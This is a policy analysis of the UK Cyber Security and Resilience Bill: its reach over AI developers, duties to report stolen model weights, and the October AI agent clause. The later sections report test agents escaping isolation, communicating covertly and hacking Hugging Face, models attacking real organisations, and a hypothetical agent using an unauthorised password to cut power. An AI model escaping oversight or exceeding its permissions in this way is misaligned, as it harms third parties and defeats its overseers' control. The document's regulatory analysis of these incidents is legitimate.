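Clause 24 would let a minister make regulations adding an activity to the regime if the minister considers it essential, in all or part of the UK, to the economy or to everyday life. The UK government calls this a high bar and expects the minister to base a decision on evidence such as threat intelligence and impact assessments. The minister would have to consult, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

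The minister would first need to define the activity. Selling access to models is easier to defend as essential than training them, because an outage could stop customers' work. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, hospitals could go on using the existing ones. To justify treating training as essential, a minister would have to argue that the economy relied on a steady supply of better models, or that cyber defenders would soon be helpless without them.

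The best argument for protecting model weights is that a hostile state could use them against Britain, but this does not fit the test in clause 24 well. The definition of critical national infrastructure includes a national security criterion, which clause 24 lacks, so a minister could not add AI development merely because theft of the weights would be dangerous.

In January a minister described essential services even more narrowly, as those whose failure would pose an "imminent threat to life". An MP quoted this on 16 June while arguing that the food supply should qualify. Other MPs proposed adding large retailers, vehicle manufacturers, local authorities and political parties. None of the new clauses debated that day would have made AI development an essential activity.

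Ministers might also be able to regulate AI developers without calling AI development essential. They could regulate companies that provide an "activity-critical supply", meaning goods or services without which an essential activity would be at risk of disruption. For example, regulations could cover every developer of a model that hospitals needed in order to operate safely. The developer wouldn't have to sell directly to the hospital, as it would under individual designation, but the regulations would cover only systems connected with that supply.

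Making AI development itself an essential activity would allow the regulations to cover the computers used to train models, including those holding the weights of unreleased models. This would be a large advantage, because none of the Bill's other routes would reliably protect such models.

The company would have to carry on the activity in the UK. Google DeepMind probably meets that condition because it has researchers in London, even if the training computers are abroad, and the regulations could require measures outside the UK. But DeepMind Technologies might not control those computers, so the regulations would also need to cover whichever Alphabet company does.

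According to the factsheet, ministers couldn't use these powers to create criminal offences or regulate matters unconnected with network and information systems. They could set fines of up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. They could require two people to approve a download of model weights, but couldn't forbid a laboratory to train a model because they objected to what the model might do.

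### National security directions

Clause 43 suits a known threat to model weights better than any of the routes into regulation do. A minister could direct a regulated company to take or stop an action if a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. A compromise includes unauthorised access and loss of confidentiality, and the risk need not involve interruption to an essential service. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate.

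Suppose MI5 learned that a foreign intelligence service had recruited an administrator at a regulated developer. A minister could order the company to suspend the administrator's access within a day, search its logs for signs that the weights had been copied and appoint an outside specialist to help. The minister could also forbid the company to disclose the order, which might stop the administrator from learning that MI5 had identified him.

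Only regulated companies could receive these orders:

- operators of essential services, including large data centres
- regulated digital and managed service providers
- designated critical suppliers
- other companies that ministers had brought in by regulations

Based on its 2024 financial accounts, DeepMind Technologies would not obviously be any of these. The minister might instead direct the Google company that sells Gemini to restrict DeepMind researchers' user accounts. That would protect the version on sale. It might also protect a research system if breaking into that system would make the version on sale easier to attack.

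The minister would normally have to consult the company first and lay the direction before Parliament, but could skip either step if taking it would harm national security. If the direction conflicted with another British regulatory requirement, the minister could lift that requirement as far as necessary. The clause would not let the minister lift a conflicting duty under American law.

A company that broke a direction could be fined £17 million, or up to 10% of its worldwide turnover once ministers had made regulations on how to calculate turnover. A continuing breach could cost £100,000 a day. Inspectors could enter the company's British premises and demand documents held anywhere, but they couldn't inspect a server in California.

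Like the proposed vendor powers, directions depend on a minister already knowing about a threat. A direction could help to catch a spy whom MI5 had already identified, but it wouldn't make every developer look for spies, so directions are a poor substitute for a standing duty.

### Whether the Bill should name AI

Liz Lloyd gave the government's clearest statement on AI companies in a written answer on 17 February 2026, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. She wrote that the Bill "does not specifically bring large language models or AI companies into scope", but that an in-scope organisation that uses AI would have to manage the risk of hackers attacking it. Her example was a language model in the everyday software available to hospital staff.

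This amounts to a technology-neutral approach, though Lloyd didn't use that term. The law would regulate a hospital because people need hospitals, and the hospital would have to secure its software whether or not it contained AI. Laws written this way become outdated more slowly, and Parliament doesn't have to agree on what counts as AI. Lloyd also said that the defences against AI-driven attacks are essentially the same as those against traditional ones.

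The approach works well for the hospital's own security, because the hospital can limit which records a model sees and stop it from sending them elsewhere. But the hospital can do very little about an administrator in the developer's data centre who copies the model's weights, so a duty on the user does not replace a duty on the developer.

PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, thought the Bill should explicitly mention machine learning. It argued that engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software through its code, but a trained model can fail because of a pattern that nobody wrote or reviewed. The group wanted a code of practice for machine learning systems in critical infrastructure, reliable ways to shut them down and a channel for sending incident data to AISI.

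Some MPs shared parts of this concern. PauseAI UK quoted Oliver Dowden, who warned at second reading that Britain might be "in the foothills of the risk posed by agentic AI". For the June debate, MPs tabled amendment 6, under which AISI would have received technical information about incidents involving machine learning within 72 hours. Its wording closely followed PauseAI UK's draft. Alex Sobel's shutdown clause also named AI systems.

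These proposals would have helped the government learn about failing AI systems or turn them off, but none would have required a developer to protect its weights from spies. To create that duty, Parliament would need to specify which companies had it and which copies of the weights it covered; adding the words "artificial intelligence" to the Bill would not be enough. Neither the government nor its critics in the Commons had proposed such specifics by June.

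Under the Bill, ministers could still use a statement of strategic priorities to direct regulators' attention to AI, and a code of practice to recommend ways to protect model weights. Like the telecoms code, the code of practice would not be binding in itself, but regulators would give it weight. Neither document could bring an unregulated developer into the regime.

### When the duties would start

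The powers to make regulations, including the power to add new activities, would take effect on the day the Bill became law, and most of the new duties would take effect later. National security directions were not on the November 2025 list of provisions that would start immediately, so their start date needs checking in the final commencement clause.

According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the government planned to consult on the details, lay regulations before Parliament, and then introduce the changes in phases. In January the law firm still expected the Bill to come into force in 2026. Compliance Hub (2026), a less authoritative source, did not expect the main duties to apply until around 2028.

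The Bill would count consultation carried out before its powers took effect. A minister who wanted the law to cover AI development could therefore have officials ask developers now which systems hold their model weights and what it would cost to protect them.

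## Whether theft of model weights must be reported

If a spy copies a model's weights and the API keeps working, the spy and the developer may be the only ones who know. Whether the government finds out then depends on what the law requires the developer to disclose.

No British law specifically requires a company to report the theft of model weights. If a model API counts as a cloud service, the NIS Regulations may require its provider to report a theft from the servers that run it, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make that duty clearer. A theft from a research cluster usually creates no duty to report. The criminal law deals with stolen weights much more directly, but it doesn't require the victim to report the theft.

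### What the 2018 rules count as reportable

Under the 2018 rules, an incident is anything that has an "actual adverse effect" on the security of computer networks and systems, according to the ICO's *Incident reporting*. Security includes confidentiality, so stealing a copy of the weights from a server is an incident even if nothing stops working. But a digital service provider must notify the ICO only if the incident has a "substantial impact on the provision" of its service.

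To decide that, the provider considers the number of users affected, the length of the incident, the area, the extent of the disruption and the effect on economic and societal activities. It must also have regard to the ICO's thresholds. The ICO treats the impact as substantial if an incident meets any one of the four, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft sets out in full:

- **Availability:** the service was unavailable for more than 750,000 user-hours, counting only UK users. An outage of just over three hours for 250,000 people would be enough.
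- **Confidentiality, integrity or authenticity:** the incident compromised data the service stores or transmits, or related services, and the loss affected more than 15,000 UK users.
- **Risk:** the incident created a risk to public safety, public security or life.
- **Material damage:** at least one UK user suffered damage of more than £850,000.

These figures are in guidance rather than legislation, so they should be checked on the ICO's website before use. The ICO has promised to consult before changing them, according to Bristows' *New incident reporting thresholds for digital service providers*. The availability threshold used to be 5,000,000 user-hours, as an earlier ICO document records. After Brexit, the UK government concluded that thresholds designed for the whole EU market no longer worked for Britain.

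The provider must notify the ICO without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident. It can't wait until it has finished investigating, but it can send further details later. The ICO shares the notification with the NCSC and suggests that the provider also contact the NCSC.

Companies report very little. Figures the ICO released under freedom of information law appear to show 17 NIS incidents from 2020 to partway through 2024. Companies made another 19 reports that the ICO decided were not NIS incidents. The likelier explanation is that the reporting test covers few incidents, though digital services may have been unusually secure in those years.

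### The wider test in the Bill

Clause 15 of the Bill as introduced would extend the definition of an incident to events "capable of having" an adverse effect, and to effects on the operation of systems as well as their security. *Incident reporting* (2025), a UK government factsheet on the Bill, justifies the change on the grounds that a company currently need not report spyware, or an intruder who has gained access and is waiting, if the attack hasn't yet disrupted the service.

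This change is smaller than it looks for digital services. In a Commons committee debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), a speaker welcomed the new definition as making companies report incidents that are merely capable of causing harm. But a digital service provider would have to report an incident only if it met two further conditions:

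- It "has affected or is affecting" the operation or security of the systems behind the service.
- Its impact in the UK has been, is or is likely to be significant.

The provider would therefore probably not have to report an attack that it blocked before the intruder got into the system. A completed theft easily meets the first condition, since an intruder who can copy files has already affected the system's security, so the dispute would be about the second condition.

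To judge whether the impact is significant, the provider would consider much the same factors as now, plus any effect on its users' systems and on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. The list doesn't include national security or public security, although public security is one of the ICO's current thresholds and the one that best fits a stolen model. The government plans to set new thresholds in secondary legislation after consulting. If it drops the public security threshold without replacing it, the new law could be weaker on this point than the current guidance.

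The list originally included compromise of data "relating to users of" the service. That covers a customer's questions to a model but not the model's weights. In August 2026 Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister, tabled amendments to remove the words "users of". According to the explanation UK Parliament published with them, providers would have to consider any data relating to the service. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, described the change in early September as a broader test for reporting.

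The weights of the model that answers customers' requests are plainly data relating to the service. Removing these two words does more to get weight theft reported than any amendment that mentions AI by name, though nothing in the explanation suggests that the government was thinking of AI. The final text should show whether this change was kept.

### Twenty-four hours, seventy-two hours and the customers

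The Bill would replace the single deadline with two. The provider would have to send its regulator an initial notification within 24 hours of first becoming aware of a reportable incident, giving its name, the service concerned and brief details. It would have to send a full notification within 72 hours of first becoming aware, covering what happened, when, and the likely effects, so far as it knows them. It would have to copy both to the NCSC at the same time as it sends them to the regulator.

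A provider might notice odd logins at 9 a.m. on Monday and confirm at 4 p.m. on Wednesday that someone has copied its weights. It would say that it became aware on Wednesday, so its deadlines are 4 p.m. on Thursday and Saturday. The regulator might reply that by Monday evening the provider knew enough to see that the impact was likely to be significant. If a researcher employed by one company in the group notices the theft and a different company sells the API, it also isn't clear when the second company becomes "aware".

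After the full notification, the provider would have to take reasonable steps to work out which of its UK customers the incident is likely to harm, and tell them as soon as reasonably practicable. A theft of the ordinary weights probably wouldn't require this, because it exposes nothing about any particular customer. But if the thief also took a version of the model that an insurer had adapted with its own claims records, the provider would probably have to tell the insurer. Peers wanted faster warnings, and Baroness Harding proposed that providers tell customers within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident.

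### Three thefts

The table assumes that the API is a cloud service and that the company selling it is large enough for the rules to apply.

| What the thief copies | Duty to report under the 2018 rules | Duty to report under the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on a research cluster that serves no customers | None | None for the developer as a digital service provider; possibly one for the data centre's operator, to Ofcom and the NCSC |
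| Weights on the servers behind an API, without interrupting it | Arguable: the API provider to the ICO, within 72 hours | Probable: the API provider to the Information Commission and the NCSC, at 24 and 72 hours |
| Weights on those servers, and customers' data | Yes, if more than 15,000 UK users lose confidentiality; otherwise arguable | Very probable: the same reports, then notices to affected UK customers |

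Neither the two reporting tests nor the security duty covers the research cluster, because no customer's service relies on it. If the thief reached the cluster by breaking into the API servers, the provider might have to report the break-in to those servers, but the theft from the cluster would not itself trigger a report.

The companies that host the cluster might have duties instead. If the laboratory rents its servers from a cloud company and the intruder broke into that company's own systems, it may have to report the incident and warn the laboratory. But the cloud company might never find out about an intruder who logged in with a researcher's stolen password.

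The Bill's rules for data centres are broader than those for digital services, and could cover the cluster if it is in a British data centre above the size threshold. The operator would have to report an incident that has had, or could have had, "any other impact" in the UK that is significant. Read literally, those words don't require the incident to affect the operator's own systems. An operator that leases space to a developer would rarely know that the developer's weights had been stolen, but a developer's group that ran its own 60-megawatt site could hardly say it didn't know.

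Ofcom might therefore receive a report of a theft from servers that the operator had no duty to secure. A court might well reject this reading and require some connection with the data centre service itself. Ministers intend to set out in secondary legislation what data centre operators should consider, which could settle the question either way. None of this applies to a cluster outside the UK, such as one in Iowa.

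If weights are quietly copied from API servers, the best argument for a duty to report under the 2018 rules rests on the ICO's risk threshold. A hostile state with a private copy of a model that finds software vulnerabilities is a risk to public security in any ordinary sense of the words, and the ICO tells providers to treat meeting one threshold as enough. The provider would answer that the test in the Regulations concerns the provision of its service, which continued as before, and that it need only "have regard" to the guidance.

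The government's account of the current rules favours the provider. Its factsheet says companies needn't report spyware that doesn't disrupt the service. According to Westminster Brief, peers heard in July that companies have to report an incident only once it has caused significant disruption. This account is too simple because it leaves out the ICO's thresholds for confidentiality and risk. A provider that found such a theft today would be sensible to report it, but the ICO might struggle to fine one that didn't.

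Under the Bill, with Lloyd's amendments, the provider would have a weaker case for not reporting the theft, because the stolen weights are data relating to the service and the impact need only be likely. It could still argue that compromise of data is only one factor. It could also argue that it can't tell whether the thief is a foreign intelligence service that will attack British hospitals or a student who wants to use the model for free, which will often be true 24 hours after it discovers a theft.

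The third theft is the clearest case because ordinary privacy harm brings it within the rules. If the intruder also takes the stored conversations of 20,000 British users, the theft exceeds the 15,000-user threshold and the provider must tell the ICO within 72 hours. If only 3,000 users' conversations are taken, the duty to report under these rules depends on the arguments about public security, though data protection law will probably still require a report.

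### Why a silent copy can slip through

Legislators designed these tests for service failures. An API outage that leaves 250,000 British users without service for four hours amounts to a million lost user-hours and is reportable. Stealing a copy of the model weights over the same four hours causes no lost user-hours, because the service keeps running.

The other measures have the same difficulty. The guidance measures an incident's duration from the disruption of the service until its recovery, but copying a model does not disrupt the service, and nobody can get the copy back. The damage threshold covers only a user's losses, so the theft of a model worth billions would not meet it unless a customer lost more than £850,000. The people most at risk may be patients at a hospital that has never bought the developer's product.

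The Bill partly fixes this by counting likely effects and, after the amendments, data unrelated to users. But reporting still depends on there being a regulated service. The best way to remove that limit would be to make compromise of the weights reportable in itself, whether or not anyone was using them.

### If the thief asks for money

The government has also announced a reporting duty that would not depend on the NIS Regulations. On 3 December 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that medium and large organisations would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours of discovering them and send a further report after 28 days. Officials had earlier hoped to cover every victim (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The government intends to legislate through its forthcoming National Security Bill, so no company has this duty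 yet.

The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* describes ransomware as software used to "encrypt or steal" data, usually until the victim pays. If a gang used such software to copy a developer's weights and threatened to publish them, the attack could fit that description, even if the weights came from a research cluster.

The duty to notify may not apply if the gang simply copied the files with a stolen password and sent a ransom note. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the planned ban on ransom payments will cover extortion based on stolen data alone, but it doesn't report the same of the duty to notify. During the Commons stages of the cyber Bill, MPs considered a definition that covered data theft with a demand for payment not to publish,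 but it still required malicious software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*).

The duty would do little about espionage in any case, because an intelligence service has no reason to demand a ransom. A developer might have to report the theft of its weights within three days if a criminal gang took them, but not if a state did.

### When personal data make it reportable

The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, has a separate duty to report personal data breaches, which the ICO says applies whether or not an incident meets the NIS thresholds. A company that decides how and why to use personal data (a "controller") must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. These tests are in Articles 33 and 34, and a company should check the current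 text.

A developer is usually the controller for its own consumer chatbot, but it processes much of the data businesses send through its API only on their behalf. If that data is breached, the developer has to tell the businesses without undue delay, and each business decides whether to report the breach. One theft could therefore lead to a notification from the developer under the NIS Regulations and dozens more from its customers under the UK GDPR.

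The customers' reports might not mention the model. A recruitment firm would tell the regulator only about its applicants' details, because that is all it knows about. The regulator could receive forty accurate reports of the break-in without learning from them that the intruder took the weights.

The UK GDPR might apply to the weights themselves if a thief could get the model to reproduce real people's addresses or medical details from its training data. Copying the weights may then be unauthorised access to personal data. This argument would work for an unreleased model on a research cluster, so the UK GDPR's reporting duty is the most promising existing one for that theft. But the argument depends on what the particular model has memorised, and a developer could reasonably reply that a foreign intelligence service would not steal a language model to get people's addresses. The report would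 also go to a privacy regulator and concern the exposure of personal data, which is the least important consequence of the theft.

### Prosecuting the thief

Two Acts give the state strong powers against someone who steals model weights, but neither requires the developer to report the theft. English law doesn't generally require victims to report crimes to the police. The details of both offences need checking against the Acts.

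Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authority, for a foreign power or to benefit one, if the person knows or has reason to know that they are doing so. The maximum sentence is 14 years. A trade secret is information that people in the field don't generally know, that has commercial value which publicity would damage, and that its holder could reasonably be expected to protect. The weights of a frontier model clearly fit this definition unless the developer has released them to the public.

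The offence is well suited to prosecuting insiders. A researcher at King's Cross who copies the weights for a foreign intelligence service commits it even if her employer had allowed her to open the files for her work. If the thief acts entirely abroad, however, the offence appears to apply only where a "UK person", such as a British company, possesses or controls the secret. If someone abroad copied Gemini's weights from a server in Oregon, a prosecutor might have to show that DeepMind Technologies, and not only its American parent, controlled them.

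The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence whether or not a foreign power is involved. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison, with longer sentences for someone who meant to commit a further serious offence or to damage the system. The Act can apply even if only the hacker or only the computer is in Britain.

The Computer Misuse Act is harder to use against insiders, because prosecutors have to prove that the access was unauthorised. An engineer who had permission to download the weights and then sold them to a rival company might have a defence. The trade secrets offence wouldn't apply either, unless a foreign power was involved. Prosecutors might instead charge the engineer with fraud by abuse of position. They probably couldn't charge the engineer with theft, since English courts have held that confidential information is not property that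 can be stolen.

Prosecution also comes late and is often impossible. An intelligence officer working from his own country is unlikely to appear in a British court. If the police can arrest the thief, they still need the developer's logs and evidence from its staff, so even the criminal law depends in practice on the developer reporting the theft.

### Telling the market

A developer's listed parent company may have to tell its investors about a theft. Alphabet's shares trade in the United States, where a listed company must disclose a material cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company may delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. These details need checking against the current US rule.

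Materiality, though, depends on how much a theft matters to investors, however much it harms the public. Alphabet is so large and diverse that it might conclude that losing one soon-to-be-obsolete model wouldn't affect its value much, even if the theft had given a hostile state a useful weapon. The same theft from a company that sells little besides its models would almost certainly be material. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no such duty as private companies, so whether either has one now depends on whether it has since listed its shares.

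Market disclosure is also public, so the thief can read it. The NCSC would prefer to be told first and in private, but no duty to investors requires a developer to do that.

### Should there be a specific duty?

The main reason for a specific duty is that reporting mostly benefits others, while the developer may be embarrassed and lose customers and investors if the theft becomes known. The NCSC could warn rival laboratories that the same intruder may be inside their networks. AISI, which may already have tested the model, could explain what the thief can do with it. Government defenders could run their own copy of the model against hospital systems and repair the weaknesses it finds before the thief exploits them. These measures would be much more useful in the first week after the theft than in the sixth month.

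Ministers have resisted writing AI into the reporting rules. In February 2026 MPs debated amendments that would have made companies report whether machine learning was involved in an incident (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan replied that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority. His argument was reasonable against those amendments, which treated AI as a cause of incidents. It is much weaker against a duty to report stolen weights. Weights might be stolen through a bribe or a weak password, and the law would be identifying them as something worth protecting, as it already does with personal data.

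Confidentiality is a better objection. Officials who read a theft report learn which defences failed, and the developer may not have fixed them yet. The more officials who receive the report, the more likely the thief is to learn that the developer has noticed. The Bill offers some protection. When the Information Commission or the NCSC warns other regulated companies, it must leave out confidential information and anything that could harm the victim's security or commercial interests. But if either of them decides to inform the public, after consulting the provider, the Bill protects only the provider's security interests, so the theft could become public at a bad time for the developer's investors.

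The Bill would also let the NCSC tell authorities abroad about some incidents. In October the government proposed restricting international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This restriction matters to a developer that fears its report could reach the state that stole its weights.

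The NCSC's voluntary channel avoids some of these problems. A company can ask for help without admitting a breach to the body that might fine it, and can mark its report "for action" if it needs support. The ICO's guidance lists the incidents the NCSC will help with, including unauthorised access to key systems that the company can't resolve alone. That covers an intruder who is still in the network. It fits less well if the developer has already removed the intruder and the only remaining problem is that the stolen copy of the weights is still outside its control. In that situation, a company could most easily convince itself that it had nothing left to report.

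Voluntary reporting works best when the victim needs something from the government. A hospital locked out of its computers needs urgent help, but a large AI developer whose weights are stolen has excellent engineers and an API that still works, so it may see no benefit in reporting the theft. Nobody outside government knows how many developers have reported stolen weights to the NCSC, so we can't tell from past reports whether voluntary reporting is enough.

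A reporting duty could also lead some developers to look less hard for thefts, because it would apply only to those they discover. Parliament would also need to require developers to keep and examine access logs. Otherwise, the most careful developers would report the most thefts and look the least secure.

Some of the difficulty would disappear if developers reported to the NCSC in confidence. A developer could have 24 hours to report once it had reasonable grounds to suspect that someone had copied its weights, and the NCSC could decide what AISI, MI5 and any regulator needed to know. The law could forbid a regulator to use the report itself as grounds for a fine, but let it punish bad security that it uncovered in other ways. Baroness Harding's August amendments included a similar protection for companies outside the regime, which could report significant incidents voluntarily without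 taking on any new duty or liability merely by doing so. She coupled it with compulsory reporting of near misses, which the government also said in October that it would examine, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

The duty would have to cover training clusters as well as API servers. It would also have to cover both suspected and proven copying, because an intruder skilled enough to steal a frontier model may also be able to delete the logs.

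## The 2026 Lords amendments and the AI agent clause

For most of 2026 ministers refused to write AI into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They changed their position in October because of AI agents that escape human control, rather than stolen model weights. The AI agent clause covers incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an agent. It could eventually allow officials to inspect a frontier developer and test its models, but that depends largely on future regulations. The clause would do little about a spy who copies a model's weights.

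### The incidents behind the clause

In July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found the models had also used publicly exposed login details on other services. The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that they found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

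Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner about the test environment had given the models internet access. The models do not seem to have tried to escape.

The government's approach was to regulate hospitals and power companies for the software they use, but no hospital or power company was using these agents. The developers were testing them, and no British regulator was responsible for checking that the tests were safe. The ICO told Reuters that it was "monitoring developments closely", according to ITPro's *Reports*, but it is mainly a data protection regulator.

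AISI had also been studying what it calls "cheating", when a model pursues something outside its task or breaks the rules it was given. Its research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable. A company could therefore lose control of an agent without knowing it.

### What peers proposed

In an amendment published by UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the Bill regulates. This would stop a developer from avoiding the security duty by arguing that its model API isn't a cloud service. But the phrase is so broad that it arguably covers a shop's chatbot, which few people would want the Information Commission to regulate. The two peers mainly wanted a minister to explain what the existing definition covered.

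In early September, Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister, rejected amendments to bring AI vendors into the Bill's scope. A minister had made the government's general case for a narrow Bill in a speech on 14 July, reproduced by Westminster Brief, saying "we regulate only where we must". Lloyd had argued in February that regulated organisations would have to manage the risks of the AI they used. That argument doesn't cover the summer's incidents, because the developers themselves were using the agents.

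Lord Tarassenko tabled amendments 12, 85 and 86 on statutory powers for AISI. The Hugging Face attack was one of his reasons. With statutory access, AISI could test a model even if the developer was worried about what the test might find.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agree that AISI needs legal powers behind it, but they would give those powers to a different body. Their report, *Guardrails for Growth*, proposes a new regulator that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and stop a model's release. AISI would supply the technical evidence, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This is probably the better design because it separates the adviser from the enforcer, as the telecoms regime does. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security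 Bill in the next parliamentary session, so its plan would not depend on the cyber Bill.

Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the sector regulators. This might help if an AI agent moved from a cloud service into a power company's network, because the Information Commission and the energy regulator could otherwise each see only part of the incident. The office would also have been able to recommend adding sectors as threats emerged, and these might eventually have included frontier AI.

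The main argument against a single regulator is that it would know less about power stations than the energy regulator does. Lord Birt's clause partly allowed for this objection. Before the office took on any functions, ministers would have had to report on how it would keep its sector expertise, according to UK Parliament. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator.

It also rejected an emergency shutdown power, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones had called the power a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. The Mondaq article argues that a kill switch works only if other countries agree when and how to use it. This objection holds for a model running on servers in several countries, but much less for an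 agent running in one British data centre.

### From refusal to a government clause

On 12 October, about five weeks after Lloyd's refusal, the government announced it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI-related risks. The Cabinet Office listed "loss of control", in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, among these risks. It also warned that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The NCSC and AISI were already working on how to respond to such an incident.

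Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the announcement for containing no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that any reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). A week later the government answered part of her criticism by tabling the AI agent clause, but her concern about who would have to report remains.

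Miller, of the AI security firm HelmGuard, says the Hugging Face attack is widely seen as the reason for the clause. It can't be the whole reason, because the attack was public knowledge weeks before Lloyd rejected the peers' amendments. Parliamentary procedure may explain some of the timing. Peers debated the Bill in Grand Committee in September, but they don't vote on amendments there. At report stage they can vote and defeat the government. Ministers may have preferred writing their own clause to the risk of having to accept one of Lord Tarassenko's.

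The Lords agreed the clause at report stage on 26 October and gave the Bill its third reading on 2 November. The government updated its factsheet the next day. MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords would return to the Bill on 7 December. MPs probably changed or rejected at least one amendment, because the Bill would normally have gone straight to Royal Assent if they had accepted them all unchanged. The official record of 24 November should show whether this affected the AI agent clause.

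At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming".

### The wording of the clause

The clause applies to an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, so losing either is enough. A company has oversight if someone can see what the agent is doing, and control if someone can stop or redirect it. An engineer who watches an agent delete files while it ignores her commands has oversight but has lost control. If the agent's monitoring fails, the company has lost oversight, even if someone could still switch the agent off.

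Anthropic's incident is a less clear case. Its models were carrying out a hacking exercise, but the targets turned out to be real. Anthropic could argue that it never lost control of the models, but it didn't know what they were attacking, which looks like a loss of oversight.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". A company that had never monitored its agents might argue that it had no oversight to lose. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, since accepting it would reward the most careless companies. The regulations could remove the doubt by defining loss of oversight to include failing to establish it.

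The clause leaves its definitions, including that of an AI agent, to regulations. The government's October announcement described agents as able to "perform complex tasks with little human supervision", which is useful as an explanation but too vague for a legal test. A program that automatically restarts a failed server has no human supervision, but engineers have used such programs for decades. A better definition would depend on whether a trained model chooses its own next step.

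Ministers could also use the regulations to create functions for inspecting and testing AI systems, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads this as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models. Miller describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident. According to Telecompaper, the purpose is to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. That would justify asking for an agent's logs after a power cut, but would less clearly justify testing a model that had not been involved in any incident.

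Ministers would have to consult before making the regulations, and Parliament would have to approve them. The final text should show which approval procedure applies and whether the clause sets a maximum penalty. Until the regulations take effect, the clause doesn't require anyone to report an incident or allow an inspection.

### Whom the clause reaches

Smith writes that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The factsheet, as reported, puts the duties on regulated operators, such as energy companies and hospitals. Both accounts could be accurate, because a clause can give ministers a wider power than they currently plan to use. A later minister could then make regulations covering developers without a new Act of Parliament. The factsheet would not prevent this, since it explains the government's policy and isn't part of the law.

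Whether the power is that wide depends on whom the clause allows the regulations to cover. If they may impose requirements on "persons" generally, they could cover a developer that has no other duties under the Bill. If they may cover only regulated persons, a developer would first have to be regulated in some other way, for example because its API is a cloud service. Smith suggests designating the developer as a critical supplier, but this is possible only if it supplies a regulated organisation directly.

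The narrow version, in which only regulated operators have duties, would largely fail to cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which helped bring it about. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have had to report the attack if it counted as a cloud service with British customers. OpenAI would have had no duty arising from its test, even though it had the agents' records and had designed the conditions they escaped from.

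The Prime Minister's later statements don't suggest that the government thinks it has already solved this. The guardrails he proposed at the end of November included one that developers should be "quick to report incidents", but 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* presents it as an aim for international agreement. In the UK, he asked the companies to be transparent. Datactics chief executive Stuart Harvey told ITPro that Britain should instead consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

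### An energy company's agent

Suppose an electricity company builds an agent on a London developer's model to plan repairs. The agent is allowed to read a map of the network but not to operate equipment. One night a manager tells it to clear a backlog of repairs before morning. The agent finds an engineer's password in an old file, logs in to the control system and switches off a substation so that a crew can start early, which cuts power to thirty thousand homes for two hours.

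The electricity company is a regulated operator and would have to report a serious enough power cut whether or not an agent caused it. The new regulations could also require it to explain the agent's part in the incident. The company could hand over its instructions to the agent, the permissions it had set and the log of the agent's actions.

But the company couldn't explain why the model had used a password it had no permission to use. The developer might be able to, because it has its own safety test results and may have received complaints from other customers. If a dozen customers had seen the same behaviour, perhaps only the developer would know. If regulations covered only the electricity company, the regulator would get a thorough account of the power cut but wouldn't be warned of the next one.

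The electricity company could try to get the information through its contract with the developer. A large customer might succeed, but a small water company has little bargaining power with Google or OpenAI.

Even if the regulations covered developers, officials would still have to request information from the right company, because the company that sells the API may not employ the researchers who understand the model. A duty to provide information held by any company in the group would avoid this problem.

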